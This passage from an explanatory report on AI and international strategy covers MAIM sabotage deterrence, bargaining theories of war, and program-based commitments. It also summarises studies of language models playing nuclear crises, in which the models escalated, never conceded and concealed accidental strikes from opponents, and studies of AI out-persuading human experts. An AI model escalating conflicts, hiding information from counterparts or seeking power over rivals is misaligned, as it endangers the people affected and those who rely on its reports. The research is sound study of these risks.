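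In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that make nuclear deterrence reliable. They think MAIM lacks four of them: a clear red line, a visible attack, a known attacker and a shared understanding of the rules. It may also lack the other three, since sabotage might fail, a state might lose its ability to respond, and an AI, unlike a warhead, can escape its owner's control.

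Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this is the wrong test, because MAIM does not depend on retaliation. A saboteur doesn't need to survive a first strike, and a project that fears sabotage has reason to be cautious even if it would never learn who was responsible. This answers part of the objection, but they also say that early acts of sabotage can show a rival that it has crossed a line. The rival can't learn that from a training run that fails for no obvious reason.

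For MAIM to work, states must be able to see a dangerous project, judge when it has gone too far, disable it and avoid starting a wider war.

### Seeing the project

Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that the first of these conditions is the weakest. Spies and satellites can count chips and data centres, but progress also depends on algorithms, which are much harder to observe. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that needed far less money and infrastructure than its leading American competitors. Senior officials from the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them.

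A state might miss a rival's new model design and do nothing until the rival had won, or it might see the rival stockpiling chips for an ordinary national cloud service and attack needlessly.

False alarms could be common even with good intelligence. Suppose one large AI project in 20 is a real bid for dominance, and a spy agency recognises 90% of real bids but wrongly raises the alarm over 10% of harmless projects. About two-thirds of its alarms would be false, because harmless projects are so much more common.

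Arnold adds that AI research takes place at many sites and can advance suddenly, and that the spying MAIM relies on could itself provoke a crisis. A spy who learns how close a rival is to superintelligence may also learn how to build one. A state that expects sabotage has a strong reason to spread false information that makes its progress look slower.

Other authors think a large project would be hard to hide. Katzke and Futerman point to its electricity use, its supply chains and the movements of its researchers. Delaney expects American security to be too weak to keep Chinese intelligence out. But he notes that many influential people in China doubt that today's language models can lead to superintelligence. Chinese analysts could therefore see exactly what an American laboratory was doing and still underestimate it.

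Inspections would help, and Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat of sabotage would give states the leverage to demand them. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute considers this circular, because a state can't credibly threaten to respond to something it can't see, and it needs the inspections to see it. The state could threaten other targets until its rival allowed inspections, but those threats would be much more dangerous.

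Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They are right that rejecting MAIM wouldn't remove the fear of a hidden project. But the extra stability they claim for MAIM comes largely from inspections and other transparency measures, so it depends on rivals agreeing to those measures.

### Choosing a line

Hendrycks and colleagues propose treating an "intelligence recursion" as a red line. They use the term for a large number of AI systems doing AI research without human help, rather than assisting human researchers as they do now.

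Wildeford and Delaney doubt that a state could recognise when a rival had crossed this line. The rival could approach it in small steps, none of which would seem to justify an attack. AI already does a growing share of the work at leading laboratories, and the last human contributions may disappear gradually. Abecassis adds that a developer can get closer to automated research without aiming for it. A model trained to write better software will probably also be better at improving AI, and engineers can make it more capable after training by giving it better tools.

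Timing is also in dispute. Abecassis thinks a recursion might move too fast for anyone to spot it and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections have recursion taking months to years to reach superintelligence, which would leave time for sabotage.

They also say deterrence doesn't need exact lines. American generals have indicated that they might answer a destructive enough cyberattack with nuclear weapons. They haven't said how destructive it would have to be, but no rival has taken down the American power grid. Delaney gives the example of Russian aircraft near NATO territory. Russia doesn't know exactly what would lead a NATO country to shoot one down, and the uncertainty probably makes it more careful.

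These examples support ambiguity about the response more than about the offence. A government knows when its power grid has failed or a foreign jet has entered its airspace, but it may not know whether the AI systems in a foreign data centre are working alone.

Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at the factories that make advanced chips or at the concentration of large numbers of chips in data centres. Both are easier to monitor. But states would then have to prevent advanced AI development altogether, rather than try to stop it at the last safe moment, and this would delay some of its benefits.

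### Stopping the project

Abecassis doubts that sabotage could do more than slow a project down. If someone corrupts a training run, the developer can resume from the last good copy. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian nuclear equipment, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises he describes, the American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other's projects but never halted them, though he acknowledges that the sample is small.

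*Against racing to AGI* notes that few cyberattacks have had a large effect, even in wars involving states with advanced cyber forces. If cyberattacks are too weak to sabotage a rival's project, the attacker has to use missiles or give up.

Delaney is more optimistic about the saboteur's chances. Most computing power for AI is in a few places, and moving it to hardened sites would take time and money. China could also plant malicious code in an American model, or merely claim to have done so, and the American military might then be afraid to rely on that model. A nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere could damage electronics across the country and set AI back by years, but this would itself be a use of nuclear weapons.

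If a rival's lead is short, delaying its project may be enough. Delaney counts sabotage as successful if it delays American AI development by at least six months, which would almost erase the average American lead of seven months. A defender of MAIM who commented on Wildeford and Delaney's article said that stealing a rival's model can also count as sabotage because it narrows the gap.

It is less clear that the prospect of a delay would deter anyone. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a commentary from the research organisation RAND, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) object that a state loses its project whether it gives it up or rivals sabotage it, so it may as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja quote this objection in their reply.

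Suppose a project costs $100 billion, success would be worth $2 trillion to the state, and sabotage would stop the project nine times in ten. The expected return is still $200 billion, twice the cost. To deter the state, rivals would have to make sabotage even more reliable or threaten further harm. Abecassis describes adding such a threat as a move from *deterrence by denial*, which makes an action likely to fail, to *deterrence by punishment*, which makes the actor regret it even if it succeeds. Punishment carries a greater risk of war than denial.

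Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't deter a determined rival. The rival would have to spend money on protection that it could have spent on research. It might also choose safer ways of developing AI if its opponents threatened only the riskiest ones. And if it ignored every warning, its opponents would know what it intended. These are real advantages, but they fall well short of ensuring that nobody will build a superintelligence.

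### The risk of a wider war

The threat of retaliation can also deter the saboteur. Wildeford and Delaney note that the United States said in 2018 that it might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. A missile strike on an American data centre would be even more provocative. Chinese leaders might choose to risk American domination in the future rather than risk nuclear war now.

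Rendall and colleagues doubt that either country would attack a nuclear-armed rival over an activity that looked harmless. Most politicians have no experience of superintelligence and are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. But the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and Rendall and colleagues think a state might do so again, especially if a rival's AI was clearly improving itself very fast. A crisis over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, could also turn into a war, even if neither side had planned to attack the other's AI projects.

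Katzke and Futerman explain how a cautious government might convince itself to attack, reasoning that its rival also wants to avoid nuclear war and would therefore tolerate a limited strike. Having cyberattacks and conventional missiles as options could make an attack more likely, because they seem less likely than nuclear weapons to provoke full retaliation. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about an AI race in which players who fell behind regularly resorted to military conflict.

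Critics also disagree with Hendrycks and Khoja about who would be the aggressor. Rehman and colleagues call threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja say this description better fits the pursuit of total dominance, and that sabotage would be self-defence. Today most governments regard AI training as a normal commercial activity and a missile attack on a data centre as an outrage. Hendrycks and Khoja expect this to change, as attitudes to nuclear strategy changed after 1930, when hardly anyone would have taken mutual assured destruction seriously.

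In December 2025, eight months after his article with Wildeford, Delaney tried to estimate the chance that Chinese sabotage will make the United States back down. He gives a 70% chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence. If China does expect this, he gives a 60% chance that it will carry out effective sabotage, and if it does so, a 60% chance that the United States will back down. Multiplying the three gives about 25%. The result is sensitive to small changes in these estimates, and would double if each were 80%.

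Three groups of RAND researchers have studied the danger of attack or alternatives to threatening one. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash, sets out what would make a state more or less likely to strike first. A later version of their work found that an attack is most likely if leaders believe in powerful AI. The newsletter Import AI concludes that explaining to leaders how important AI could be might therefore make an attack more likely.

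Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience in place of threats of preventive war. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also proposes making the AI industry more resilient, without slowing American progress. Greater resilience conflicts with MAIM, which needs data centres to stay vulnerable. Hardening a data centre gives its owner less to fear from sabotage but leaves a frightened rival with fewer options short of a missile strike.

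### The Manhattan trap

Katzke and Futerman's "The Manhattan Trap" is named after the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb. Some Americans want a similar programme for superintelligence because they believe that whoever builds it first will have a decisive military advantage. The trap is that if rivals believe this too, they have as strong a reason to attack the programme as the Americans have to start it.

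The paper considers three reasons why rivals might not threaten to sabotage a US superintelligence programme. They might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then they would not be racing to build it, and the United States would have no need to beat them. The programme might be secret, but it would probably be too large to hide. Or the rivals might expect to win, but then the race would be so close that nobody could slow down for safety without risking defeat.

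Better security doesn't solve the problem, because rivals who can't steal the research have more reason to attack. If they can steal it, they can keep up and the programme gains little. Concentrating the work at a few guarded sites would make theft harder, but an attacker would need to hit fewer targets.

The argument is strongest against those who want to race only because they fear someone else will. It is weaker against a government that wants dominance for its own sake, which would have a motive to race even if its rivals had no interest in superintelligence. American leaders might also be convinced that superintelligence would be decisive while Chinese leaders were not, in which case the American programme might go ahead without provoking anyone until late.

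Katzke and Futerman describe the situation as a *trust dilemma*, in which each side would rather hold back as long as the other does. In their example, each state gets a payoff of 10 if neither races and 1 if both do. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. This threshold depends heavily on the payoff from racing alone. If that were 9 instead of 2, the chance would have to be more than one in two.

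*Against racing to AGI* also concludes that racing makes sense only if the opponent races, and warns that one state's decision to race can push the other to do the same. Rendall and colleagues describe three dangers for a state that enters a race: a rival might overtake it, the race might start a war, or humans might lose control of the AI. MAIM is mainly a response to the first and third dangers, and critics fear that it would make war more likely.

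American officials have mostly talked about winning. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project for AI, and the government's 2025 AI Action Plan called it imperative for the United States and its allies to win the race. In October 2026 Rendall and colleagues quoted President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" but found that China did not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. A Chinese official who took the American statements literally would have some of the fears that MAIM assumes, even though Wildeford and Delaney observed in 2025 that no states were yet operating under clear MAIM principles.

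### How long the standoff could last

If MAIM worked, both sides would keep using and improving ordinary AI, but neither would dare try to build superintelligence. The weaker side would not need equally good AI. The ability to spy on and damage a few large projects could deter a much stronger opponent, as a small nuclear arsenal can.

States confident of staying level in AI would have less reason to threaten each other's projects. But if progress speeds up, rivals that are level today may still fear each other's next project.

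Hendrycks and Khoja expect MAIM to last for some years, until states can replace it with something easier to verify. *Against racing to AGI* gives a reason it couldn't last indefinitely. Sabotage can destroy data centres, but it can't stop chips and algorithms from improving. If the number of chips needed for a dangerous project fell by two-thirds each year, a project that needs a million chips now would need about 1,400 in six years. The first project would be hard to hide from satellites, but the second could fit in an ordinary building. Engineers are also learning to train one model across many separate sites.

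A large project could also improve its security by using its own AI systems to find and repair the flaws that saboteurs rely on, and to watch for spies. *Against racing to AGI* warns that missiles might then be the only threat left. A state that suspected a hidden project would have to choose between doing nothing and bombing what might be the wrong site.

Fear of sabotage could also affect what kind of AI states build. To compete under threat of sabotage, a state might train its AI to seek power over rivals, which *Against racing to AGI* considers a possible route to AI that humans can't control. The paper also notes that the delay to AI development would give researchers more time to solve this problem, but it does not decide which effect would be larger.

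Abecassis's early red line might last longer than one based on what an AI can do, because inspectors could count chips at the factory and track where they went. But the inspectors would have to start while a dangerous project still needed many chips. If they started later, they would have to account for chips that had gone untracked for years.

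## Bargaining, war and escalation between equals

Two states that threaten each other's AI projects could also make a deal. For example, one might admit inspectors if the other promises not to bomb its data centres. A deal would spare both the damage of a fight, so it is not obvious why two very capable states would ever fail to agree.

The political scientist James Fearon starts from the same puzzle in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Whatever terms a war ends on, both sides would have done better to accept them at the beginning and avoid the losses.

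### The range of possible deals

In Fearon's example, two people have to divide $100. If they can't agree, they can fight, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. A fight is therefore worth $30 to each on average, so both would prefer a 50–50 split, or even a 65–35 split, to fighting.

More generally, let the stake be worth 1. If A wins a war with probability p, and fighting causes losses of a to A and b to B, then A can expect p − a from fighting and B can expect 1 − p − b. Both prefer any split that gives A between p − a and p + b to war. With p = 0.5 and losses of 0.1 each, A's share can be anything from 0.4 to 0.6.

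A range like this exists whether or not the rivals are equal. If A would win nine times in ten, the range becomes 0.8 to 1, and B still does better by accepting a small share than by fighting for a larger one. The more a war would destroy, the wider the range. The zero-sum games described earlier have no such range, because playing them destroys nothing.

Fearon's result depends on three assumptions: that both sides recognise there is one true probability of victory, even if they don't know it; that neither enjoys gambling with the survival of its state; and that the stake can be divided. He names Hitler as a possible exception to the second assumption.

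### Hidden strength

If both people in the example were certain of winning, each would expect $80 from a fight, and no division of $100 gives both $80. Rational opponents with the same information should reach the same estimate of their chances, so they can disagree only if one side knows something the other does not.

Two rivals could avoid a war by sharing what they know, but each gains from appearing stronger than it is. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, the Russian government refused to compromise over Korea and Manchuria because it thought Japan too weak to attack. Japan had better intelligence about the Russian forces in the region and knew how much its own army had improved. It would probably have preferred a compromise to a war. But Russia had no reason to believe Japan's claims about the quality of its army, and explaining how it planned to win would have made it harder for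 Japan to win.

More information can also make war more likely. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) gives the example of Britain in the 1930s. The British government made concessions to Germany while it was unsure how much Hitler wanted, but as it became more certain, it concluded that he wanted more than it was willing to give.

### Stakes that cannot be split

Only one prince could take the Spanish throne, and a dispute over the choice led to the Franco-Prussian War. Fearon thinks stakes are rarely as indivisible as this example suggests, because states can compensate each other with money or concessions on other matters. They can also draw lots, as Mafia families reportedly did to share out construction contracts.

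Powell argues that if a war would give each side an even chance of winning an indivisible prize, both should prefer a coin toss, which gives them the same chance without the damage of war. But the loser could still go to war afterwards, so Powell treats indivisible stakes as a problem of keeping promises, and counts two rational causes of war instead of Fearon's three.

Being first to build a superintelligence may also look like an indivisible prize. Rivals could agree to share what it produces, or draw lots to decide who builds it, but the losers would then have to trust the winner.

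### A rival about to grow stronger

A party has a *commitment problem* when it cannot make a promise that will still be in its interest to keep later. Fearon shows that this can cause a war even between rivals who are equal today and understand each other perfectly.

Suppose A and B divide a stake worth 1 in every period, for ever. Each values a payoff in the next period at 0.9 times the same payoff now (the discount factor), so the whole stream is worth 10. A war reduces each side's payoff by 0.1 a period, or 1 in total after discounting, and the winner keeps the whole stake from then on. A would win a war now with probability 0.5, and a war in any later period with probability 0.8.

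For B, a war now is worth half of 10, minus 1, which is 4. If B waits, a later war would bring it only 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 a period, so A can then offer B just 0.1 a period and B will accept. Those future shares are worth 0.9 today. Even if A concedes everything in the current period, which is worth 1, peace is worth at most 1.9 to B, so B attacks.

A would be willing to promise B half of the stake forever, which would be worth 5 to each of them, while war is worth 4. But A could take more in the next period, and B knows that A would. In Fearon's account, the declining state attacks because it fears the peace it would have to accept later, even if it doesn't expect its rival to invade. He thinks this helps to explain why German leaders were willing to risk war in 1914, when they saw Russian power growing.

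In Fearon's version, the rising side, A, sets the terms, while in Powell's the declining side does. The table applies both versions to this example.

| B's choice | Greatest value to B |
|---|---|
| War now | 4 |
| Peace, with A setting the terms | 1.9 |
| Peace, with B setting the terms | 3.7 |
| Peace, with B setting the terms and A's rise taking three periods | 4.9 |

When B sets the terms, it has to leave A 0.7 a period, because A could get that much by fighting. B's remaining 0.3 a period is worth 2.7 today, and the current period adds 1. In the last row, A's chance of winning rises to 0.6, then 0.7, then 0.8. A would rather wait than fight, so B can take the whole stake for three periods, and peace becomes the better choice.

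Powell finds that war follows when power shifts in a single period by more than the two sides would save by keeping the peace. The speed of AI progress therefore matters. If one side's lead is about to grow from twofold to fortyfold in a few months, as in the earlier self-accelerating example, its rival may not have time to collect the concessions that would make peace worthwhile.

Making war more damaging to B deters it less than one might expect, because it also weakens B's position in later bargaining. If war reduced B's payoff by 0.2 a period, fighting now would be worth 3 to B. Peace would be worth only 1, because A could take everything from the next period on. The loss would have to be at least 0.4 a period to keep B from attacking.

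A could also give away some of its new strength. In classical European diplomacy, a state that gained territory sometimes let its rivals make gains too, so that they had less reason to attack. A leading AI power might share chips or models for the same reason. Under MAIM, rivals would instead take that strength away by sabotage.

A large advantage from striking first can also prevent a peaceful deal from holding. Suppose war would leave each side with losses equal to 10% of the stake, and each would have a 65% chance of winning if it attacked first. Each then needs at least 55% of the stake to refrain from attacking, so no division of the stake would satisfy both. Fearon doubts that this advantage is often enough to cause a war by itself, since the European powers had lived in peace with much the same weapons before July 1914. He thinks it more often reduces the number of deals that would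 hold.

The other is a concession that changes the balance of power. In 1939, Stalin demanded small islands that he apparently thought necessary for the defence of Leningrad. Finland refused, partly because it feared he would use them to press for more, and the two countries went to war. A state would have the same worry about handing over chips to settle a dispute with a rival.

Commitment problems don't fully explain long wars. In a later paper, *Fighting rather than Bargaining*, Fearon notes that protracted conflicts often end in negotiated settlements, which is hard to explain if the two sides were fighting because they couldn't trust any settlement.

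### What greater intelligence would fix

Leaders with the same information may still disagree about who would win, because war is complicated and people make mistakes. Fearon treats this as a failure of reasoning and suspects it may matter more than military secrets. If secrets were the main cause, a leader whose opponent refused to back down should sometimes conclude that the opponent was stronger than expected, but Fearon knew of no clear case where this happened.

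Superintelligent analysts would probably make fewer such mistakes. They might also be better at dividing stakes that are hard to split, since they could search far more combinations of payments and concessions than human diplomats can.

Secrets are harder to remove, because better AI would help each side both uncover its rival's plans and hide its own, and between equals neither effect would necessarily outweigh the other. The colonels in the Blotto game had to conceal their deployments no matter how well they reasoned. New weapons that nobody has used in battle would also make the chance of victory harder to estimate.

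Greater intelligence helps least with the commitment problem. B's decision to attack was not a mistake, so a more intelligent B would make the same decision, perhaps earlier. Greater ability would help only if it gave A a way to make its promise binding.

### Binding promises and binding threats

The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a bargainer can gain by giving up options. An army that burns the bridge behind it cannot retreat, so its enemy has to take its threat to fight seriously. In the first example, war was worth 0.4 to each side. If A makes it impossible for itself to accept less than 0.59, B's best reply is to take the remaining 0.41.

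AI systems might be able to bind themselves in ways that people cannot, because others may be able to read a program's code. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz described *program equilibrium*. In a prisoner's dilemma, both players do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each gains by defecting whatever the other does. In Tennenholtz's version, each player submits a program that can read the other's program before choosing a move. One such program cooperates if the other program is identical to it, and defects otherwise. If both players submit this program, they both cooperate. Neither gains by submitting a different one, because the other player's program would then defect.

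Changing a single character would break this agreement. In 2019, Caspar Oesterheld, a researcher on cooperation between AI systems, proposed a more robust program. It cooperates immediately with a small probability, and otherwise simulates how its opponent would act against it and does the same. The small chance of immediate cooperation keeps two such programs from simulating each other forever, and they can cooperate even if different people wrote them in different ways.

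In the preventive-war example, A could show B a program that will keep giving B half of the stake. B would need to know that A will really run this program, that A has no second system elsewhere, and that A's government can't replace the program in the next period. B can't learn any of this by reading the code. The last point is the hardest for states to establish, because a government that can correct its AI can also make it break a promise.

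Wei Dai has discussed a more drastic solution, in which AI systems merge. Two rivals could build a new system together, give it goals that compromise between their own, and transfer their resources to it. Neither would have to trust the other afterwards, because neither would control anything. Both would have to watch the construction closely, and would probably transfer their resources in small steps, so that neither could seize the other's share halfway through. These are only proposals, and they suit governments, which would have to give up power, less well than AI systems that control their own resources.

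The same techniques could also make threats more credible. A program that demands a 0.59 share and fights if refused is as easy to inspect as one that offers half. Program equilibrium can support any split that both sides prefer to war, so it can make agreement possible but doesn't determine the terms.

Suppose A and B must each decide, without seeing the other's choice, whether to commit to demanding 0.59. If only one commits, the other accepts 0.41. If neither does, they split the stake evenly. If both do, they fight and get 0.4 each. Committing therefore loses a side 0.01 if the other also commits and gains it 0.09 if the other doesn't. If nothing distinguishes the two sides, in the only equilibrium each commits 90% of the time, so they fight 81% of the time. With a lower demand of 0.55, each would commit half the time and they would fight a quarter of the time.

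Daniel Kokotajlo has called a related danger the "commitment races" problem. Each side wants to commit before its rival does, so it may commit before thinking carefully about what it is committing to. Equally fast rivals have no reliable way to settle who goes first. One defence is to commit in advance to refusing unfair demands, but this could still lead to war if the two sides disagree about what is fair. It also gives little protection against an actor with almost nothing to lose, like the small group in Christiano's example that threatens to destroy everyone's resources.

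### Language models in a simulated nuclear crisis

Nobody can yet observe superintelligences bargaining, but researchers have put today's language models in charge of imaginary states. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself. The 21 games lasted 329 turns in all.

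On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. They acted at the same time and had 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The side that took the more aggressive action generally gained territory. A side won immediately if it led by five points; otherwise, the side that was ahead at the last turn won. Nuclear-level actions carried a 5–15% risk of accidentally becoming more extreme, and only the side that took the action knew it was an accident.

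Every game had a winner. Payne reports that 86% ended in knockout, although his table of game lengths implies 19 of 21, or about 90%. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession or withdrawal. The mildest action any model took was to return its forces to their starting positions. After a nuclear-level action, the opponent reduced its aggression only 25% of the time.

Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 95% of games. This figure overstates how often the models fired nuclear weapons, because it counts every action from a limited nuclear strike upwards, including two options that were threats to attack cities. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme action and an accident escalated it to all-out war.

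The models also withheld useful information, as Fearon's theory would predict. Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games, but no model told its opponent about one, even though the prompts invited the models to consider it. Opponents treated the accidents as deliberate aggression. An explanation might not have helped much, since a model that had attacked on purpose could have made the same excuse.

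### The matches between copies

The three mirror matches come closest to a contest between equals, and they went very differently.

| Model on both sides | Credibility of each side | First nuclear step | Length of game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | High | Turn 4 | 7 turns |
| GPT-5.2 | High | Turn 6 | 40 turns |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Low | Turn 1 | 9 turns |

In the Claude match, one copy was almost four points behind by turn 5 and close to losing by knockout. On turn 7 it threatened the other side's cities, while its opponent made a lesser nuclear threat. The copy that had been behind gained nearly nine points from its low point and won. Payne concludes that high credibility on both sides can speed up a conflict, because each side believes the other's threats and escalates in response.

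Three games are too few to support this. Both copies of GPT-5.2 also found each other highly credible, and their game lasted until the 40-turn limit without either side doing more than announce that it might use nuclear weapons. The two matches also used different scenarios, with Claude playing a rising power against a declining one and GPT-5.2 playing a test of alliance leadership. The record of the Gemini match is inconsistent because the table lists nine turns, but Payne quotes a remark from turn 16.

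In an appendix, Payne describes the GPT-5.2 match as a stalemate. One side finished 0.48 points behind, while a knockout requires a deficit of five. Some games started with a deficit of 0.3, so the balance may have moved by less than 0.2 points in 40 turns. The claim that every game had a winner therefore depends on counting a tiny lead as a victory.

The copies were equally skilled, but their resources and positions were unequal. One state had 1,944 nuclear warheads and 16 army divisions, and the other had 347 warheads and 140 divisions. The prompts described one leader as cautious and the other as unpredictable and willing to take risks. One side was always the designated aggressor.

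The scoring also favoured escalation. Each side could gain territory only if the other lost it, and the damage of war did not count directly towards the result. So no settlement could give both sides a better score than fighting, and a model that made concessions would usually have hurt its own chances. The models' refusal to concede is therefore weak evidence of what they would do in a crisis where both sides could gain from a deal.

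Deadlines changed the results. In games with no deadline except the 40-turn limit, Claude won all six of its games against other models and GPT-5.2 lost all four. In games with an earlier deadline, Claude won two of six and GPT-5.2 won six of eight. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines came with different stories, so he can't fully separate the effects of the two. In one of these stories, both models read that whoever struck first would probably survive and that hesitation meant annihilation.

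### Asking for one decision at a time

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on single decisions instead of whole games. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, and the researchers varied which country had to act and how the prompt described the danger. Each model answered every version five times, for about 380,000 answers.

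In the 76 scenarios about escalation, models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8% (Baidu's ERNIE) to 23% (GLM, another Chinese model) of their answers. Gemini chose actual use most often, in only 1.9% of its answers, but was also the most likely to choose no escalation.

These figures look much less alarming than Payne's, partly because each of Payne's games gave the models many chances to escalate. The games averaged about 16 turns, or about 31 decisions by the two players combined. If each decision had an independent 1.9% chance of nuclear use, about 45% of games would include it. Decisions in a real crisis are not independent, because an attack by one side makes an attack by the other more likely.

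The models were often inconsistent. A model gave the same answer all five times on only 43% of the escalation prompts. Seven of the eight chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea, and three became more likely to choose them when the prompt mentioned a nuclear strike and a risk to the state's survival. Jensen and colleagues did not mark any answer as correct, so the benchmark measures what models tend to choose, not how well they choose.

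Jensen and colleagues summarise two studies from 2024 that had already found similar tendencies in older models. Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues found that most models escalated in wargames between invented countries, often suddenly and without a clear pattern, and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a simulated US-China crisis and found that the models could be more aggressive and that their choices shifted when the scenario changed.

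Together, these studies give good reason not to assume that a language model that was cautious in an earlier test will be cautious in a crisis. They are much weaker evidence about how a superintelligence would act. The models learned from human writing, including a large literature on Cold War strategy, so their answers may reflect how people write about nuclear crises more than what a very capable strategist would do. A system that changes its advice when someone rewords the question is also a poor stand-in for the rational actors in Fearon's model.

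Payne's models could make public statements and threats, but they couldn't inspect each other's code or sign an agreement that would bind them on later turns. Jensen and colleagues' models had no live opponent to negotiate with. So neither study could show whether more capable systems would use code inspection or binding agreements to keep the peace or to make more effective threats.

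## How persuasive AI is against people and human experts

An actor that can't defeat its rival or strike a deal with it may still be able to change the minds of the people on the other side. How far this could go depends first on how well an AI can persuade people who have no AI to argue back for them. Researchers have tested this on tens of thousands of people.

In most of the experiments, people rate how strongly they agree with a statement from 0 to 100, discuss it by text with a persuader, and then rate it again. A control group talks about something else or has no conversation. The *attitude shift* is the difference, in points, between the two groups' average ratings at the end. An average shift of 10 could mean that everyone moved by 10 points, or that one person in five moved by 50 and nobody else moved.

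### AI against debaters and canvassers

*AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) tested AI against the strongest human persuaders the researchers could recruit. In four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, persuaders held 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. Three experiments were about British policy questions, and the fourth was about giving money to charity. The AI persuaders included several leading models, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and in the policy experiments the researchers told them to rely on facts and evidence. The researchers did not tell participants whether they were talking to a human or an AI.

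The weakest human group was a random sample of 132 workers from the survey platform Prolific. The researchers also held a four-round tournament for 1,154 people to find talented amateurs, and invited roughly the top tenth to the main experiment. The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose which positions everyone would argue and spent about eight paid hours researching them. The 19 canvassers came from a British fundraising company and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

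All the groups except the random workers competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The tournament winners and debaters also earned more for each conversation if they did well compared with the AI.

| Human persuaders | Hourly pay | Attitude shift | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | £12 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | £24 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | £140 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
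| Elite debaters | £30 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Skill mattered less among humans than it does in chess. World-class debaters beat random survey workers by only 3.6 points, even though the debaters had picked and researched their positions. The canvassers did no better than the amateurs from the tournament, perhaps because text conversations about policy are unlike their usual work.

The AI's lead was largest among people who initially disagreed. It was 8.7 points for a person a quarter of the way up the range of initial agreement and 3.7 points for a person three-quarters of the way up.

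Human chess and Go players have improved by studying the programs that beat them, so the researchers let 43 of the debaters study the AI. Over two four-hour sessions, the debaters practised with the AI and read its instructions. They could also see how far each of their earlier conversations had shifted the other person's attitude, and what the AI would have said at any point. Afterwards they made 54% more checkable claims per conversation, but they shifted attitudes by only about 1 point more than before, a difference that could be due to chance. The AI still shifted attitudes by 4.1 points more than they did. The best individual score by any debater or layperson was 9.9 points, four points below the AI's average in the same experiments.

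### AI against campaign advertising

Political campaigns rarely send a champion debater to each voter, so advertising is a more realistic comparison for AI. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models in two surveys with 19,145 people. They measured the share of people who took a given side, so their figures can't be compared with measures of how far attitudes shifted.

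The share of people who supported cheaper college tuition for illegal immigrants was 20.3 percentage points higher among those who had talked to an AI than in the control group. A campaign-style video raised it by 13.5 points. The AI models raised opposition to a higher minimum wage by 13.6 points, while a video in an earlier study raised it by about 5.9 points after adjustment for differences between the samples. The videos lasted a minute at most and the conversations typically ran to seven turns, so the AI's larger effects may partly come from having more of people's time, rather than from greater skill.

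Opinions of well-known politicians are harder to change. In December 2025, Lin and colleagues published experiments in *Nature* on three national elections, including one with more than 2,300 Americans before the 2024 presidential vote. According to AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026), an AI arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, about four times the effect of a traditional advertisement. An AI arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. Smithsonian Magazine's *Can Chatting With an AI Bot Shift Our Political Beliefs* reports this second shift as more than two points.

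In Canada and Poland, opposition voters shifted by about 10 points. The effect also reached double digits for a Massachusetts ballot measure on legalising psychedelic drugs (Vargiu and Nai, 2025, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*). Most Americans had probably thought much more about Trump than about psychedelics. According to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, people felt somewhat warmer towards the candidate they opposed but seldom changed how they planned to vote.

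### Speed, length and the number of claims

*Throughput* is the rate at which a persuader produces written content. The elite debaters wrote about 54 words per message and spent a minute and a half on each. The AI wrote 294 words per message and replied in under a second.

When Hackenburg and colleagues made some of the AI models write messages about as short as the coached debaters' and wait about as long before sending them, the AI's lead over the debaters disappeared. The estimated difference was 0.0 points, plus or minus about 1.7.

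Each of the AI's messages was only as persuasive as one from a well-prepared champion. The AI won by sending far more text in the same time, which is closer to an advantage in resources than in skill.

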